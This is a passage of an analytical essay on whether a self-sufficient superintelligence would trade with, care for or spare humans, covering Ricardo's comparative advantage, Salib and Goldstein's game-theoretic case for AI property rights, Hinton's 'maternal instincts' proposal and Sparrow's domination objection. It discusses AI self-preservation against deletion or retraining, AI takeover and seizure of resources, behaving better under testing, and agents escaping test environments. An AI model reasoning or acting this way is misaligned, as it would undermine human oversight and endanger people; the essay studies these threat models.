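A self-sufficient machine with nothing more to learn from people might still want to buy things from them. It wouldn't have to be fond of them, because each side in a trade only has to prefer what it gets to what it gives. People might have something to sell even to a machine that did every job better. Economists have known since David Ricardo's work in the early nineteenth century that a country can gain by trading with a neighbour that makes everything less efficiently, because of what they now call comparative advantage.

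### Hotdogs and buns

Yudkowsky works through an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, from his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Suppose Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs.

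| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia makes | 30 hotdogs, 30 buns | 15 hotdogs, 60 buns |
| Freedonia works | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania makes | 30 hotdogs, 30 buns | 45 hotdogs, no buns |
| Sylvania works | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Both countries eat as much as before and work less. Making one hotdog takes Freedonia as long as making 2.25 buns, but takes Sylvania only as long as making 1.5. Sylvania is slower at both jobs but gives up fewer buns for each hotdog, so it has a comparative advantage in hotdogs. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog benefits both countries, and here the price is 2.

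Freedonia saves only one hour by trading, though. It could demand better terms, but even if it left Sylvania no better off than without trade, it would save just four. Now suppose that Sylvania's land would save Freedonia seven hours and that seizing it would take two. Conquest would then save a net five hours, so Freedonia does better by taking the land.

Ricardo's argument compares trading with not trading, and assumes both countries will still exist either way. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage did not protect Native Americans from European settlers. Both sides could have gained from peaceful trade, but the settlers may have valued the land at least as much as the labour of the people living on it.

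### Earning a living from a machine

Trade can keep people alive only if they earn enough to meet their needs. The machine must also gain more by leaving people the land, energy and materials they use than by taking those resources, after subtracting the effort and losses involved in taking them.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose a robot could look after a rack of servers for $2,000 a year. The machine intelligence would pay a person up to $2,000 to do the same work, but someone who needs $5,000 a year to live can't accept that for long. Yudkowsky compares people's position to trying to sell an Oreo for $77 to Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion. Arnault might get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the Oreo, but he won't pay that much if a shop sells them for less.

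Even a good wage might not keep a human worker safe. Suppose the machine pays a technician $6,000 a year for work that would cost it $8,000 with robots. It gains $2,000 a year from hiring her. If the field that feeds her would earn the machine $10,000 a year under solar panels, it would be $8,000 a year better off taking the field and losing the technician. She is safe only if seizing and holding the field would cost more than that.

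A human body uses about 100 watts, so if crops store about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, feeding one person takes 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels with an efficiency of 20% could turn that sunlight into 2,000 watts of electricity, enough to power one or two modern AI chips. This rough comparison leaves out the cost of the chips and panels, and everything people need besides food. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could make more of what a superintelligence values from a given amount of sunlight than the superintelligence could.

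### Why nobody hires ants

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, disputes the common argument that machines probably wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. She thinks people who make it misunderstand the ants, which could do plenty of work worth trading for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, checking walls for smoke or chasing other insects off crops. We can't get most of this work by force, which only lets us kill the ants and take the little food they have.

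By Grace's estimates, a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. The colony eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and Grace guesses that $5 would be enough to attract the ants away from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony takes three weeks to strip a bandicoot, a small marsupial, with 1.5 kilograms of meat, it moves about 70 grams a day. That is more than the crumbs that fall on the cafeteria floor in a day, which Grace thinks weigh less than a bread roll, or about 50 grams.

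Grace thinks we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. They also might not be able to remember a deal for five minutes. A machine could talk to us, and we could keep a promise, so neither obstacle would prevent trade. The two sides wouldn't need to share many concepts either. She thinks we could gain a lot from ants just by getting them to understand that they should leave the house.

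She admits that ants can do things we can't, and that people may eventually have no such skills to offer machines. In her cafeteria example, a $300 robot vacuum that lasts three years would cost under 30 cents a day, while the ants need $3 just to eat, so we wouldn't hire them even if we could explain the job to them perfectly.

Communication would also make ants easier to bully. Grace suggests that ants might leave the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, or in return for not being killed. The second offer is a threat, and it lets people keep the honey. A machine that can talk to people could likewise offer them something they want or threaten them.

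### Horses after the car

Horses could take orders, and people fed and housed them for thousands of years because their work was worth the expense. Then cars and tractors arrived. The horse population fell by over 80% from its peak around 1910, according to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Some of the remaining horses were still useful on farms or in sport, and others had owners who loved them.

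A horse in 1950 could pull as much as one in 1910, but it was often no longer worth the cost of keeping, like the orchard's bees once drones were cheap. The website adds that even fewer real horses would have survived if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate.

Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, and so far they have always found other work when machines took their old jobs. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence would have better options than people for almost everything. For example, doctors who use AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself. Even if a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds far more diverse than ours.

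The medical example proves less than it seems to, since comparative advantage already assumes that people are worse at the job and that the machine hires them so it can do more valuable work. The comparison with horses is more worrying because it depends on whether the machine's cheapest substitute costs less than keeping a person alive, regardless of who does the job better.

Horses also owned nothing. If they had owned the pastures, they could have lived on the rent long after anyone needed their labour. People own nearly everything at present, so they could live on rent from the machine, but only if it had a reason to respect their ownership. If it were strong enough to evict them, it would save money by doing so.

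### Machines as property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that people give machines such a reason by recognising that machines can own property. Salib is the law professor who argued that AIs would avoid improving themselves, and Goldstein is a philosopher. They consider AI systems whose goals partly conflict with people's and which have "moderate power", meaning that they have some chance of defeating humanity but would risk a lot by trying.

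Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80%, and is free to delete or retrain it. The AI could lose everything it is pursuing, so it has reason to resist. The police and the government would support the owner, which gives the AI reason to disempower them as well.

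Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. People attack an AI if they shut it down, retrain it or take total control of it. An AI attacks people if it tries to stop them from pursuing their own goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
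| **AI ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving them alone. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can.

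Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could model the situation as a different game, in which attacking is not always the best choice. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest to escape.

A right not to be deleted could keep an AI and its owners from fighting, but only if there is enough for them to share. Suppose the owners may no longer delete the AI but may still make it work for them, and that it gets 1,500 if it obeys while they get 3,500. The AI does better than the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and the owners do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. This works only because there is 5,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division could give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than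 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because people would always gain by breaking it.

### A vaccine for some computing time

Salib and Goldstein recommend giving AIs the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI with these rights could design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Without a contract, each side would be tempted to take what it wanted without giving anything back, so both would expect to be cheated and neither would deal. In Salib and Goldstein's figures, each side gets 1 if they fail to trade and 3 if they complete a deal. Courts make cheating unprofitable by forcing the cheat to pay.

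No court could enforce a promise not to overthrow humanity, since the winner would leave no court to sue in. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on the accumulated value of ordinary deals. Each is worth only 3, but after 1,667 of them each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful attack. The game then looks like this:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
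| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000 each |

An AI does best by trading if it expects people to trade, and by attacking first if it expects them to attack. Peace therefore requires each side to trust the other's intentions, so Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people could still get the AI's labour for nothing. Giving up free labour would be a sacrifice, which would make it better evidence of people's intentions than an announcement.

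They cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. But trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany, for example, traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, neither side could do the other's work for less than the other needed to live on.

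### A shortage that people don't share

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something to sell. At first they can sell resources, but Salib and Goldstein accept that once the machines have finished buying these, people will have to sell their own labour. Their example is an AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers. It can copy itself, so it never runs out of time, but each copy needs chips and electricity.

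If a machine that searches for primes is short of chips, it may prefer to hire people to maintain its servers, because every hour of chip time it uses to steer a repair robot is an hour not spent on primes. People don't need AI chips to live, so it could offer them electricity and vaccine formulas in exchange. If it is short of electricity instead, people are competing with it for what it needs most, and it would do better to take all the power stations and let people "starve in the dark".

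Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might end a shortage of electricity by inventing fusion power, which would make chips the limit again. But chip factories use electricity, land and metal. A machine that could build the factories quickly would therefore have a use for the electricity, land and metal that people own, even if it was short only of chips. The repair robot may also not need the scarce chips. If a cheap processor can steer it, hiring a person to do the repairs frees no chip time for finding primes.

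Supervising people also takes time. In another of their examples, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 of legal work, so she pays Betty $300 to do it. If Alice then had to spend forty minutes correcting Betty's mistakes, she would lose about $667 of legal work and would do better to prepare the return herself, even if Betty worked for free. A machine that thinks much faster than people might likewise lose more by instructing and checking them than it gained from their work.

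### How much future trade peace requires

The figure of 1,667 deals assumes that the machine values a deal in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that if it valued later deals less, peace would generally just take more of them. This is true only up to a point. If each deal counts for a fraction δ of the one before, even an endless series is worth only

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ),

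which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, that is easy enough, since the machine could value next year's deals at about 80% of this year's. With one deal a year, it would have to be almost perfectly patient.

The same formula applies when trade might end. Suppose that after each deal the machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a cheaper supplier and never needing people again. It can then expect about 1,000 deals, worth 3,000 in total, so it does better to attack at once.

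The game also makes peace look more secure than it is, because an attack sets the attacker's total at 5,000 whenever it happens. A machine that had earned 9,000 from 3,000 deals would therefore lose 4,000 by attacking. A real machine would presumably keep what it had already gained. Past trade might give it reason to trust people, but its only reason not to attack them would be the trade still to come. Whenever it expected fewer than 1,667 further deals, it would gain more by attacking. Salib and Goldstein do specify that the game must have no fixed end, because a side that knew when the last deal was coming could plan its attack around it.

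### When the machine can win cheaply

War also destroys resources, which gives both sides a reason to compromise. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. On average, each side would get 40% by fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. The first row of this table is their example, and the other two extend it to stronger machines.

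| Machine's chance of winning | Resources destroyed | Machine's expected share from war | Share people could keep in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1–2% |

A peaceful division exists in every row, but the most that people could keep falls from 60% to 2%. If the machine were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it would have no reason to leave them anything. Trade would help people by creating new wealth. If it increased the total by 5%, people in the last row could keep up to about 7% of the original amount, but nearly all of that would depend on the value of their work to the machine.

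A machine that becomes stronger can also break an earlier agreement. When it has an even chance of winning a war with people, it might agree to let them keep half of everything. Once its chance reaches 99%, it would do better to break the agreement, and people who saw this coming would have reason to strike while they still could. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. They think trade avoids the trap because it makes both sides richer. That gives both sides a reason to wait, but it doesn't prevent the machine from breaking the agreement later.

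For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights that people have. AIs would have no right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. The law could also forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, and could set penalties according to how much a violation helped an AI escape control. An AI with money and contracts would have something to lose, so fines might deter it. People could also make AIs lose more by going to war, for instance with a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if machines attacked. Even an off switch that worked only some of the time would help.

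Others who favour legal rights for AI disagree about the off switch. *Against Coercion* (2026) claims that people's ability to turn a superintelligent AI off is its main reason to take over. The paper proposes giving the AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and of the computing power it needs to exist. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that rights would outlaw such a switch by arguing that a shutdown procedure would be at least as safe and feasible if AIs had rights, since courts routinely settle conflicts between one person's rights and another's. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI offline temporarily without doing it permanent harm. That may do little to reassure a machine that expects people to retrain it before they turn it back on.

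### The limits that Salib and Goldstein accept

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain every machine. A low-power system can't seriously threaten people, so they can control it whether or not it has rights. A high-power system can defeat them while losing almost nothing, and it gains nothing from their labour. Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider for rights are that powerful.

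Rights could make things worse for people if a moderate-power AI used its earnings to become a high-power one. People would then lose a war they might have won earlier. Salib and Goldstein think rights would still reduce the danger overall, because without them war with a moderate-power AI is practically certain. This conclusion depends heavily on their choice to model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. If such an AI would often leave people alone anyway, rights would prevent fewer wars but could still help it grow strong enough to win one.

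### Trade after independence

Unlike dependence, trade can pass the first test, because a self-sufficient machine could survive without people and still find it cheaper to hire them for some jobs. But if people could no longer harm the machine, the profit from their work would be their only protection. For trade to protect them, that profit would have to exceed what the machine could gain by taking their land and energy, and their wages would have to keep them alive. The profit disappears once machines reach the stage that Cotra calls supremacy, where an industry runs better without people.

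A machine with good reason to keep trading with people would still not be serving them. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, it could sue anyone who tried to destroy it.

On the second test, trade is like dependence in that it can survive a complete change of goals, but only if the machine's new goal is one it can never fully achieve. A machine that only wanted one cup of coffee might have plenty of idle chips, and so no reason to pay people to save it time. Machines with endless goals therefore have the most reason to hire people, but they also have the most use for people's land.

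A machine's improvement affects human wages in two opposite ways. Salib and Goldstein emphasise that a more capable machine gives up more by doing menial work, so it should pay people more to do that work. But it also does the work faster, which lowers the amount it would pay. Suppose that looking after a rack of servers takes 10 hours of chip time worth $100 an hour, so the machine would pay a person up to $1,000 to do it. After a redesign, an hour of chip time is worth $1,000 but the job takes only half an hour, so the machine would pay at most $500.

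## Machines that care about people

If people's welfare were one of a machine's final goals, the machine would have a reason to look after people even if they were of no use to it. Similarly, most parents care for a baby, who can't work or pay for its care, because its welfare matters to them for its own sake.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would care about people. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton expected any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control. Hinton thought companies' plans to keep such systems submissive would fail because the systems would be much smarter than the people supervising them.

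### A baby in charge of its mother

In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton said he had looked for cases in which something much less intelligent controls something more intelligent, and knew of only one, a baby and its mother. He attributed this to evolution. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she genuinely cares about it. He had no faith in off switches, because a more intelligent machine could persuade whoever was in charge of the switch not to use it. It might explain that the electricity would fail and people would starve.

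But a baby doesn't control very much. It can get its mother out of bed, but it can't choose its food or refuse a vaccination. She hears from its crying that something is wrong, then decides what to do about it. She looks after the baby but doesn't serve it in the sense used here. Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that he would rather have a machine like a mother than one like an assistant, since people can dismiss an assistant but "you can't fire your mother".

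Most parents hand over decisions as their child becomes able to make them. People would not catch up with a machine that kept improving itself, so it might never judge them ready to make their own decisions.

Evolution may also be a worse model than Hinton suggests. Natural selection favoured mothers whose offspring survived, not necessarily mothers who cared about every baby. A hamster under stress, for example, may eat some of her litter. Hinton wants the machine's care to be unconditional, like that of a mother who wants the best for a disabled child who will never be as clever as she is. Many human mothers are like that, but a developer who imitated the process that produced them might get a machine whose care depends on circumstances, as the hamster's does.

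### What the proposal leaves open

Hinton told a Toronto conference in 2026 that AI systems must care more about us than about themselves, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He has said much less about how to build such a system. At Ai4 he admitted that the technical route wasn't clear to him, and in Toronto he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

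By October 2026, Hinton had also proposed, in a Vienna lecture reported in News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, that an AI should learn good behaviour first, from carefully chosen data, and see bad behaviour only once it knew enough to recognise it as bad. Developers now train a model on everything, so it can also play the part of a psychopath, and then use people's ratings to suppress the bad tendencies. Hinton compared this to painting a rusty car.

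Better data would not settle whose wishes should count. Hinton told Zhao that asking an AI to align with human values is like asking someone to draw a line parallel to two lines at right angles, because people's values conflict. He was criticizing other people's plans, but an AI that cared for eight billion people as a mother cares for her children would have the same problem.

He also expects some AI mothers to go wrong, and hopes the others will restrain them. Whether they can depends on whether the failures have a common cause. Suppose there are ten equally powerful machines and each has a 5% chance of not caring about people. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least six of the ten don't care is about three in a million. If all ten have the same training, and the 5% is the chance that it fails, there is a 5% chance that none of them cares.

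### Objections to the metaphor

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. TechCentral.ie agrees, and adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee its behaviour once its incentives changed. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that there is a maternal instinct to copy. Many mothers don't bond with their babies straight away, and research suggests that attachment often grows with time.

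Neither objection rules out a machine that cares about people. A machine doesn't need hormones to have people's welfare as a final goal, just as it doesn't need a stomach to have the goal of growing wheat. If mothers often learn to care, that is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to train a machine to care. The objection about incentives is more serious, because a machine that only imitated care would have no reason to continue once the imitation stopped benefiting it.

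Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, said at Ai4 that building collaborative relationships between people and AI would be smarter than trying to instil human values. But a machine that doesn't care about people would have reason to collaborate only while it needed them or gained from trading with them, and both reasons may run out. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", takes a view closer to Hinton's. After AI agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, he told Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, that the models were amoral rather than evil, and that the episode showed the importance of making AI care about humanity.

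Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, thinks he has framed the problem wrongly. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. She objects to putting people in the baby's position, so her objection would apply even if Hinton's plan worked perfectly.

### Raising a machine in a toy world

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried to build a very small version. In his simulated world, a few people sometimes ask for water, and a neural network in the role of the child has two steps to bring it. If the water is poisoned, the network can swap it for clean water first. The network can also do a task of its own for a reward. Balogh suggests picturing a child who is asked for a glass of water while playing a video game.

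A second network, the mother, checks each action the child proposes. If an action is harmful, the mother blocks it and the correct one happens instead. The child learns to reproduce these judgments so that it can act without the mother. The judgments must account for later consequences. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, using one on the child's own task harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to swap the water and deliver it, so only swapping the water at once counts as acceptable.

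Balogh proved that if a network's objective and inputs don't depend on what happens to other people, it learns exactly the same behaviour whichever outcomes its designer labels as harmful. In this model, care therefore has to come from outside the learner's own objective. He also found that a safeguard can fail if it only reduces the value of harmful actions. Suppose a thirsty person asks a child for water while the child is playing a game. Bringing the water is worth 3 to the child, and the safeguard divides the value of any harmful action by 100. If ignoring the request and playing on is worth 200, the safeguard reduces that to 2 and the child brings the water. If a better game makes it worth 500, the safeguard reduces that to 5, so the child keeps playing and the person goes thirsty. A veto works however good the game is, because it removes harmful actions from the child's options.

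In a second toy world, where the child prepares a response before saying it, networks with the full protection produced no harmful words in 270 conversations. This is some evidence that care can last after the teacher leaves and the child keeps learning. But Balogh fixed in advance what counted as harm, and also protected the veto and the rule for updating the network from the child's own rewards. He did not test a child more capable than its mother. He also has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism, which is the most important question for Hinton's superintelligent mother.

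### The price of sparing people

A machine that cared about people much less than Hinton wants might still let them live, if that took very few of its resources. Some optimists go further and say that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone even if it didn't care about people, because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky wrote his essay with the hotdog and bun example to refute this argument.

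He imagines a machine that builds a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors around the whole Sun. To spare people, it would have to leave a hole so that sunlight could reach Earth. The share of the Sun's light that Earth intercepts is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of its orbit. With r as Earth's radius and d as its distance from the Sun, that is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

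or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. People's bodies use far less energy than the whole planet receives. At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

How much the machine gives up depends on what it has to provide and what it risks. The first and third rows of this table use Yudkowsky's figures, and the others extend them.

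| What sparing people costs the machine | Share of everything it has | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Under a tenth of a cent |
| Sunlight to grow their food, if crops store 1% of it | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | About 4 cents |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A one-in-a-million risk that people build a rival that takes everything | 10⁻⁶ | $170,000 |
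| A permanent gap in the shell all the way round Earth's orbit | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | About $7 million |

The last row is much higher because Earth moves. To leave only a small hole, the machine would need collectors that moved out of the way as Earth went past. With fixed collectors, it would have to leave a whole band empty.

Yudkowsky argues that a low price doesn't matter to a buyer who doesn't want the goods. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a fancy biscuit, but his decision depends far more on whether he wants it than on his fortune. The size of the solar system is therefore irrelevant. A machine that cares about people could keep them alive with a tiny part of Earth's own sunlight, but one that doesn't care would have no reason to spare even that.

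### A very small kindness

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, argues that even a very small concern for people could cover so small a price. Suppose a machine's main goal is worth 1 to it if it spends everything it has on that goal, and proportionately less if it spends less. Let w be what people's survival is worth to it on the same scale, and c the share of its resources that sparing them would use up. It spares them if

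w > c.

If the machine has to give up only Earth's sunlight, a concern for people of one part in a billion is enough, because it gains about twice what it gives up, but one part in ten billion is too little. So the machine wouldn't have to care about people nearly as much as a mother cares about her baby.

But c must include everything the machine would give up by sparing people, and the sunlight may be the smallest part. A machine with a concern of one part in a billion would not accept even a one-in-a-million risk of a rival. It might deal with the risk by watching people closely and forbidding them to build computers, which would keep them alive but end their way of life. The machine would also give up much more by sparing people while it was still fighting for control. If killing them would raise its chance of winning from 98% to 99%, sparing them would lose it a hundredth of everything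 it hoped to gain, about 22 million times what it would lose in sunlight. A slight concern might therefore give people good protection only after the machine had won, when most of them were already dead.

Soares and Yudkowsky reply that training does not ensure that a machine will care about people at all, or that it will care about them as they are. On the first point, Yudkowsky remarks that even if Arnault spent $77 apiece on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and that there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. He would therefore be unlikely to pick any particular one, and a machine with randomly chosen interests would be just as unlikely to pick humanity.

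However, a machine's interests depend on its training. Developers train AI systems on text that people wrote, much of it about people, and then reward the systems for helping people. It would be a little surprising if none of the resulting goals involved people.

The second point is much harder to answer, because many goals that involve people don't require real ones. Suppose that training leaves a machine with a fondness for satisfied users. The sunlight that falls on Earth could keep eight billion people alive, but only some of them would be satisfied. If the machine instead covered the planet with solar panels of 20% efficiency, it could run about 35 trillion simulated users at a kilowatt each, all designed to be delighted. Like the artificial horse, the simulated users would need fewer resources than the real ones and provide more of what is wanted from them. Making the machine care more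 about satisfied users would not help, because it would only strengthen the machine's reason to build the panels.

A machine that cares only slightly about people may also do the minimum that satisfies this concern. If it cared about the survival of the species, keeping ten thousand people in a sealed habitat might be enough.

Soares thinks that getting a machine to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving all of alignment. That seems too strong in one respect. A tiny concern doesn't have to outweigh the machine's other goals, so people might survive even if developers got its strength badly wrong. But developers would still have to make the machine care about the right thing.

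Christiano, then, has the better argument about how much the machine would care, but Soares and Yudkowsky have the better argument about what it would care about. Even if Christiano is right about everything, his machine would only spare people. It would leave them their sunlight, but it would refuse if they asked it for Mars or asked it to stop what it was doing, because agreeing would mean giving up far more than it was willing to give up for them.

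### Writing the care down

Whether a machine comes to care about people as they are depends largely on how developers train it. Part of Anthropic's approach is to write what it calls a constitution, a document that sets out the values it wants its models to have. In the method it described in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and the developers use these choices as the reward in further training. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell.

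This has an advantage over relying on ratings alone, because people can read, debate and change the principles. But as with the coffee robot's errands, a good record in training doesn't reveal which goal a model has learned. A model that cares about people might give the same answers as one whose only goal is to fit the principles. Hinton's complaint about the rusty car also applies to the 2022 method, since Anthropic used it on a model that had already learned from a huge, mixed collection of text.

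Testing might not reveal which kind of model the developers have. Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, reports that Hinton warned of a "Volkswagen effect" in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. Volkswagen's cars polluted less during emissions tests than on the road, and an AI system that recognised a test might also behave better while being tested.

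Others claim to have a more direct way to make machines care about people. *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI* (2026), a press release from the company Zenodelic.ai, promotes a design by Sean Webb that would give an AI a map of itself. The design would attach human welfare and user safety to that map at the highest strength, above the system's own survival. The release says the design is ready for testing on Anthropic's Mythos model but reports no test results. If the design worked, developers would still need to make sure that what they had labelled "human welfare" matched what is actually good for people.

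### When people have nothing left to offer

Care for people would survive a machine's self-sufficiency more easily than any reason that depends on what people can provide. A machine with people's welfare among its final goals would still want them to do well after it had its own power stations and robots. Looking after them would also take a smaller share of its resources as it expanded. Leaving people half of Earth's sunlight would use up half the sunlight available to a machine confined to Earth, but only about two parts in ten billion of the sunlight available to one with collectors around the whole Sun. A machine that cared only slightly about people would therefore be most dangerous soon after it became self-sufficient, before it had expanded beyond Earth.

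Hinton's answer to the second test is that a machine that cares about people would want to keep caring. He said at Starmus that a mother might long to sleep while her baby cries, but would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is Omohundro's argument about goal preservation applied to a kind goal, but the machine could still lose its care in a botched redesign.

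Improvement could also change what the machine does without changing how much it cares about people. A parent doesn't negotiate with a toddler who is about to run into the road. As the machine foresaw more of the consequences of people's choices, more of those choices might seem as dangerous to it, and it would overrule people more often out of the same concern. A machine that cared about something close to people, such as satisfied users, would get better at making substitutes for people.

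### A kind master

In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the machines were perfectly kind. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks you are unfree if somebody could stop you from doing what you want whenever they liked, even if they never do. On the more familiar view, you are free as long as nobody actually stops you. Pettit says that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take the other's interests or opinions into account.

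Sparrow writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". A dog with the run of the house can go where it likes only until its owner shuts a door. Sparrow expects that people living under a kind superintelligence would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please us, in case its mood changed. They would also find it harder to make plans, because they would have to worry about how it might respond. Pettit's "eyeball test" for domination is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test when facing the machine's cameras.

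Sparrow considers three replies. One is that a friendly machine would interfere only when it was good for us. He answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that people under a power are free only if they can contest its decisions and make their objections count. Another reply, which he associates with Russell, is that the machine could ask people what they want and then do it, like a civil service. But citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening, whereas a superintelligence could presumably defeat any such attempt.

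The last reply is that developers might guarantee that the machine would never want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this pushes his intuitions to their limit, but he still thinks we would be unfree, because the machine could harm us if it did want to. Our freedom would be safe only if the machine's design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm us, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Developers who could would also lock in any mistake they had made about our interests. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously has strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it.

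Sparrow's standard is demanding, and Hinton could reply that mothers dominate their babies and nobody thinks this is a disaster. But neighbours, relatives and courts can take a child away from a human mother who mistreats it, and her power over it ends when it grows up. In Hinton's plan, only the other AI mothers could intervene, and people would never outgrow the AI's power. Sparrow's objection also depends on people being able to choose whether a superintelligence is built. Hinton thinks that more powerful AI is inevitable, and if somebody is going to build a superintelligence anyway, people would be far better off as its pets than if it had no interest in them.

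The objection shows that people could have excellent care and no say in it, like the patients of the hospital machine, but not that a caring machine would stop caring. Li's demand for dignity and agency is a demand that people have that say. To serve people, the machine would have to care whether they can decide for themselves, even when they decide badly. It might then obey an order to switch itself off even if it expected them to regret it. In Sparrow's view, they would still be unfree because the machine could have refused.

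## Reasons addressed to the machine itself

A machine without any concern for people might still be open to argument. Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) wrote to such a machine in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter they posted on the forum LessWrong. The letter begins with a request to spare humanity, and in it they offer reasons that might suit whatever goal the machine has.

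The letter by Miller and colleagues might have an effect even though a superintelligence could presumably think of every argument in it, because AI systems learn from published text. Miller and colleagues invite readers to share copies to influence future training data. They drew on Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI*, which is addressed to a "Young AI" that is already cleverer than people but still improving itself and not yet all-powerful.

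| Kind of reason | What the letter suggests |
|---|---|
| Moral | There may be a universal morality that protects living things. If the machine has no feelings, its preferences may deserve less weight than people's. |
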